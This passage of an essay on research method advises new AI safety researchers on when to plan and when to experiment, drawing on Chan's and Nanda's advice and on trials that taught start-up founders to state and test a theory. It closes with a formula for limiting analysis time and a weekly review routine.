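In December 2024 Chan thought his main advice had held up, but he would no longer actively recommend the post. AI safety researchers had moved substantially towards experiments. Better models had made many conceptual questions from 2022 testable, and more people were evaluating dangerous capabilities, where a test can be as simple as pasting in a prompt. Junior researchers also knew that Anthropic wanted people who could produce results quickly. He would now add that small, concrete results keep people motivated.

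If the field has moved that far, newcomers may now be more likely to run experiments they can't explain than to avoid experiments. Agents make this mistake easier because they produce results quickly. Chan doesn't draw that conclusion himself, and he has no data on how often either mistake happens.

### Nanda's stages, reviews and sprints

Neel Nanda, who has supervised more than 20 papers, writes in his 2025 account of his research process that the right amount of care depends on the project's stage.

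| Stage | Goal | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Choose a fruitful problem | Holding out for the best possible project |
| Exploration | Learn as much as possible per hour | Refusing to act without a plan, or chasing one odd result for too long |
| Understanding | Find out whether a specific hypothesis is true | Accepting a favourite explanation without testing a duller one |
| Distillation | Turn the findings into a few well-supported claims | Picking the story that looks best |

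Nanda says that exploration often takes more than half of a project. Looking closely at a model's answer to a single prompt is fine during this stage but careless later, when the researcher is trying to show that a hypothesis is true, because one example is easy to cherry-pick.

Nanda advises people to keep planning apart from execution. Researchers can't concentrate on running an experiment if they keep wondering whether it is the best one, but they may spend a month on the wrong thing if they never ask. He recommends stepping back at least once a day, and for longer once a week. In the weekly review, he asks what the goal is, what progress he has made, what took the most time, what got in the way, and how to avoid repeating mistakes. He also suggests writing a plan with time estimates, but typically wouldn't spend more than a few hours on it, since the researcher will depart from it anyway.

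He would usually run fast experiments first, even crude ones, and leave a slow but conclusive experiment until the researcher knows enough to choose it well. He suggests stopping to think of a quicker way to learn the same thing before running any experiment that takes more than half an hour. On a full project, a researcher who has learned nothing new should probably try another approach after five hours, and should seriously consider doing something else after two days.

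He thinks people working up to their first full projects should work in sprints of one to two weeks. At the end of each sprint, they should spend an hour or two reviewing what happened, then move on unless the project looks truly promising. A fellow who drops two projects after two weeks each still has eight of the twelve weeks for a third.

Nanda warns that people who wait for a perfect opportunity need the opposite advice from people who get stuck on dead ends. He thinks most people know which kind they are. But researchers learn slowly whether they choose projects well, because feedback on a project can take months, while feedback on an experiment may come within hours. He suggests writing down a prediction before each decision, and guessing what a mentor will say before asking.

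All this advice comes from experience, not from controlled studies. Chan generalises from his own projects and the newcomers he met, and Nanda says his account may not suit other people. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned alignment researchers to plan more or to test sooner, but management researchers have run similar trials with startup founders.

### Teaching founders to state and test a theory

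*A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision making* (Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues, 2020) followed 116 Italian start-ups for about a year. All the founders attended ten training sessions that covered how to get market feedback. Half of them also learned to state a theory of why their business should succeed, derive hypotheses from it and test them.

*A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined this trial with three later ones, for a total of 759 firms. The researchers randomly assigned firms to the two kinds of training, and each instructor taught both. Research assistants then phoned the founders about once a month for up to 16 months, or nine in London.

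One founder who received the scientific training sold consumer electronics. He theorised that customers know little about technology and only want their problem solved, so he should advertise solutions rather than products. He tested this by advertising some memory cards as solutions for particular devices. These cards sold much better than the others, and memory cards eventually made up a third of his business.

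The table shows the average effect of the scientific training. A radical pivot is a major change in what a firm offers or whom it serves.

| Trial | Firms | Ended the project (percentage points) | Radical pivots per firm | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 | +0.26 | +€10,799 |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 | +0.01 | +€1,517 |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 | −0.47 | +€3,254 |
| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 | −0.04 | +€12,228 |
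| All four | 759 | +9.8 | −0.05 | +€6,999 |

Founders with the scientific training were more likely to end their projects, and did so about 2.7 weeks earlier on average. They were also 8.3 percentage points more likely to make exactly one radical pivot, and 3.7 points less likely to make more than two. Nanda similarly wants researchers to be willing to change direction but not to keep doing it.

The first trial alone would have led to different conclusions. Its clearest result was that scientific training made founders pivot more often, which none of the three later trials found. The effect on ending projects was too small to detect in the first trial and became clear only in the larger sample.

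The revenue result is less certain. The average difference could plausibly be anywhere from about €700 to €13,300. Many firms earned nothing, while the most successful earned €1.49 million, which alone adds about €3,900 to its group's average. It is also unknown how many of the abandoned projects would have succeeded. The higher average revenue suggests that founders did not mostly abandon their best ideas, but the follow-up was too short to show which ideas would have paid off after several years.

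Camuffo and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that a theory helps founders rank their ideas in advance, so they try the best ones first and expect less from each later change. The second is that founders with a theory are more aware that it may be wrong, so they demand stronger evidence before committing. The team worked out these explanations after seeing the results, and says other researchers should test them directly.

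Founders in both groups learned to use interviews, surveys and A/B tests. Innovation Growth Lab, which helped fund the work, says that about 80% of the training was the same for both groups, including the value of experimentation. The trials therefore did not compare thinking with testing. They show what happens when people who already know how to test things learn to say what they are testing and why. This helps people who experiment without a clear purpose, but it does not address a reluctance to run experiments.

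Messinese, a member of the 2024 team, reports a related trial in a doctoral thesis. It took place online in Italy in 2020 and compared scientific founders with "effectual" ones, who rely less on prediction. The scientific founders again ended their projects more often and earlier. This result fits the other trials, but it doesn't come from an independent group.

### Start-ups that adopted A/B testing

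The best evidence here on the effect of adding tests is observational. *Experimentation and Startup Performance* (Koning, Hasan and Chatterji, 2019) tracked 35,918 technology start-ups for 173 weeks from April 2015. About one in six used an A/B testing tool at some point. The study measured performance mainly by page views on each firm's website.

Firms that used the tools had 280% more page views than firms that didn't, but most of the gap came from differences in the kinds of firms that adopted them. Comparing each firm with itself before and after adoption reduced the gap to 46%. Allowing for other web technology the firms adopted reduced it to about 12%, and allowing for each firm's existing growth trend, to 8.5%. The benefit took roughly a year to appear.

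Firms that adopted testing launched 9% to 18% more products, and extreme outcomes became more common. The chance of a week with no page views rose by 0.7 percentage points, and the chance of a week with more than 100,000 rose by 1.4 points. Younger firms were more likely to fail sooner, while older ones were more likely to grow large. The youngest may have lost page views by testing, though the estimate is also consistent with no effect.

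The published version, *Experimentation and Start-up Performance* (2022), gives a much larger benefit, with performance improving by 30% to 100% after a year of use. Such a large difference between versions suggests that the figure depends heavily on how the team measured and modelled performance, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. A firm might also have adopted testing at the same time as it hired better managers, and adjusting for its past growth would not fully remove that problem.

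### What carries over to research labs

Founders can see within months whether customers are buying, but an alignment team may have only a proxy for success. Ending projects earlier helps only when early results predict later ones reasonably well, and in theoretical work they seldom do.

The findings probably apply best to short empirical projects by inexperienced researchers. Founders in the three later trials had about two and a half years of entrepreneurial experience on average, and many MATS fellows are similarly new to research. Stating a theory and a test takes only minutes, so a lab can adopt the habit without waiting for stronger evidence. Buying better testing tools is a larger commitment, and the A/B results suggest it may do little for a team that doesn't yet have ideas worth refining.

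A trial with researchers would need about 700 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point difference in how often people drop projects. Even a large programme would probably need several years to enrol that many fellows. A smaller trial could measure how many days pass before a more common event, such as each fellow's first informative result.

### A weekly routine

The time limit for analysis should grow with the commitment, but more slowly. Suppose unlimited analysis would add a fifth to a project's value, and that one day of analysis achieves half of that gain, two days achieve two-thirds and three days achieve three-quarters. For a commitment of D days of work, the gain minus the time spent is largest after

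√(0.2 × D) − 1 days

| Commitment | Days of work | Limit on analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a week | 1–5 | Ten minutes |
| Four weeks | 20 | 1 day |
| Twelve weeks | 60 | 2½ days |
| One year | 250 | 6 days |
| Five people for two years | 2,500 | 21 days, shared among them |

The formula gives zero days of analysis for projects of up to a week, where the ten-minute estimate is enough. The assumed gain of a fifth is a guess, and halving or doubling it changes the limit for a twelve-week project to 1.4 or 3.9 days. Spending also counts, so at $250 a day, the $70,000 needed to train two models is equivalent to 280 days of work, which justifies about six and a half days of analysis.

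If the MATS fellow spent two and a half of the original four days on analysis, a day and a half would remain for building a crude probe. The fellow should stop analysing sooner if the choice is already clear, or if a mentor has vouched for both projects.

1. On Monday, take 20 minutes to write down the project's goal, what you want to know by Friday, and any decision that needs analysis. Next to each decision, write your current choice and its time limit.
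2. When the limit runs out, act on the choice you have. Extend it only once, and only if you can name a fact that would change your mind and say how long it would take to find.
3. On each of the other mornings up to Friday, take ten minutes to pick the experiment that should teach you the most per hour. Write down the result you expect and why. Then run it, and don't reopen the question until the next morning unless something breaks.
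4. If an experiment has sat on your list for a week, do a two-hour version that day or delete it.
5. On Friday, take an hour to write one sentence about what each result changed. Show the sentences to a colleague, who will notice vague ones more easily than you will.
6. Every second Friday, decide whether to continue the project, using the budget and the target result that you fixed at the start.

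This takes two hours a week, or 5% of a 40-hour week. It makes up for that time if it prevents one wasted half-day every two weeks.

You can also use the Friday sentences to work out which advice you need. If your analysis ran over its limit and the choice stayed the same, it makes sense to halve the limits for the following week. If there are more than a third of your results that you can't write a sentence for, it's better to start no new long runs until you can explain the old ones. An agent's result counts as unexplained until you have checked it.
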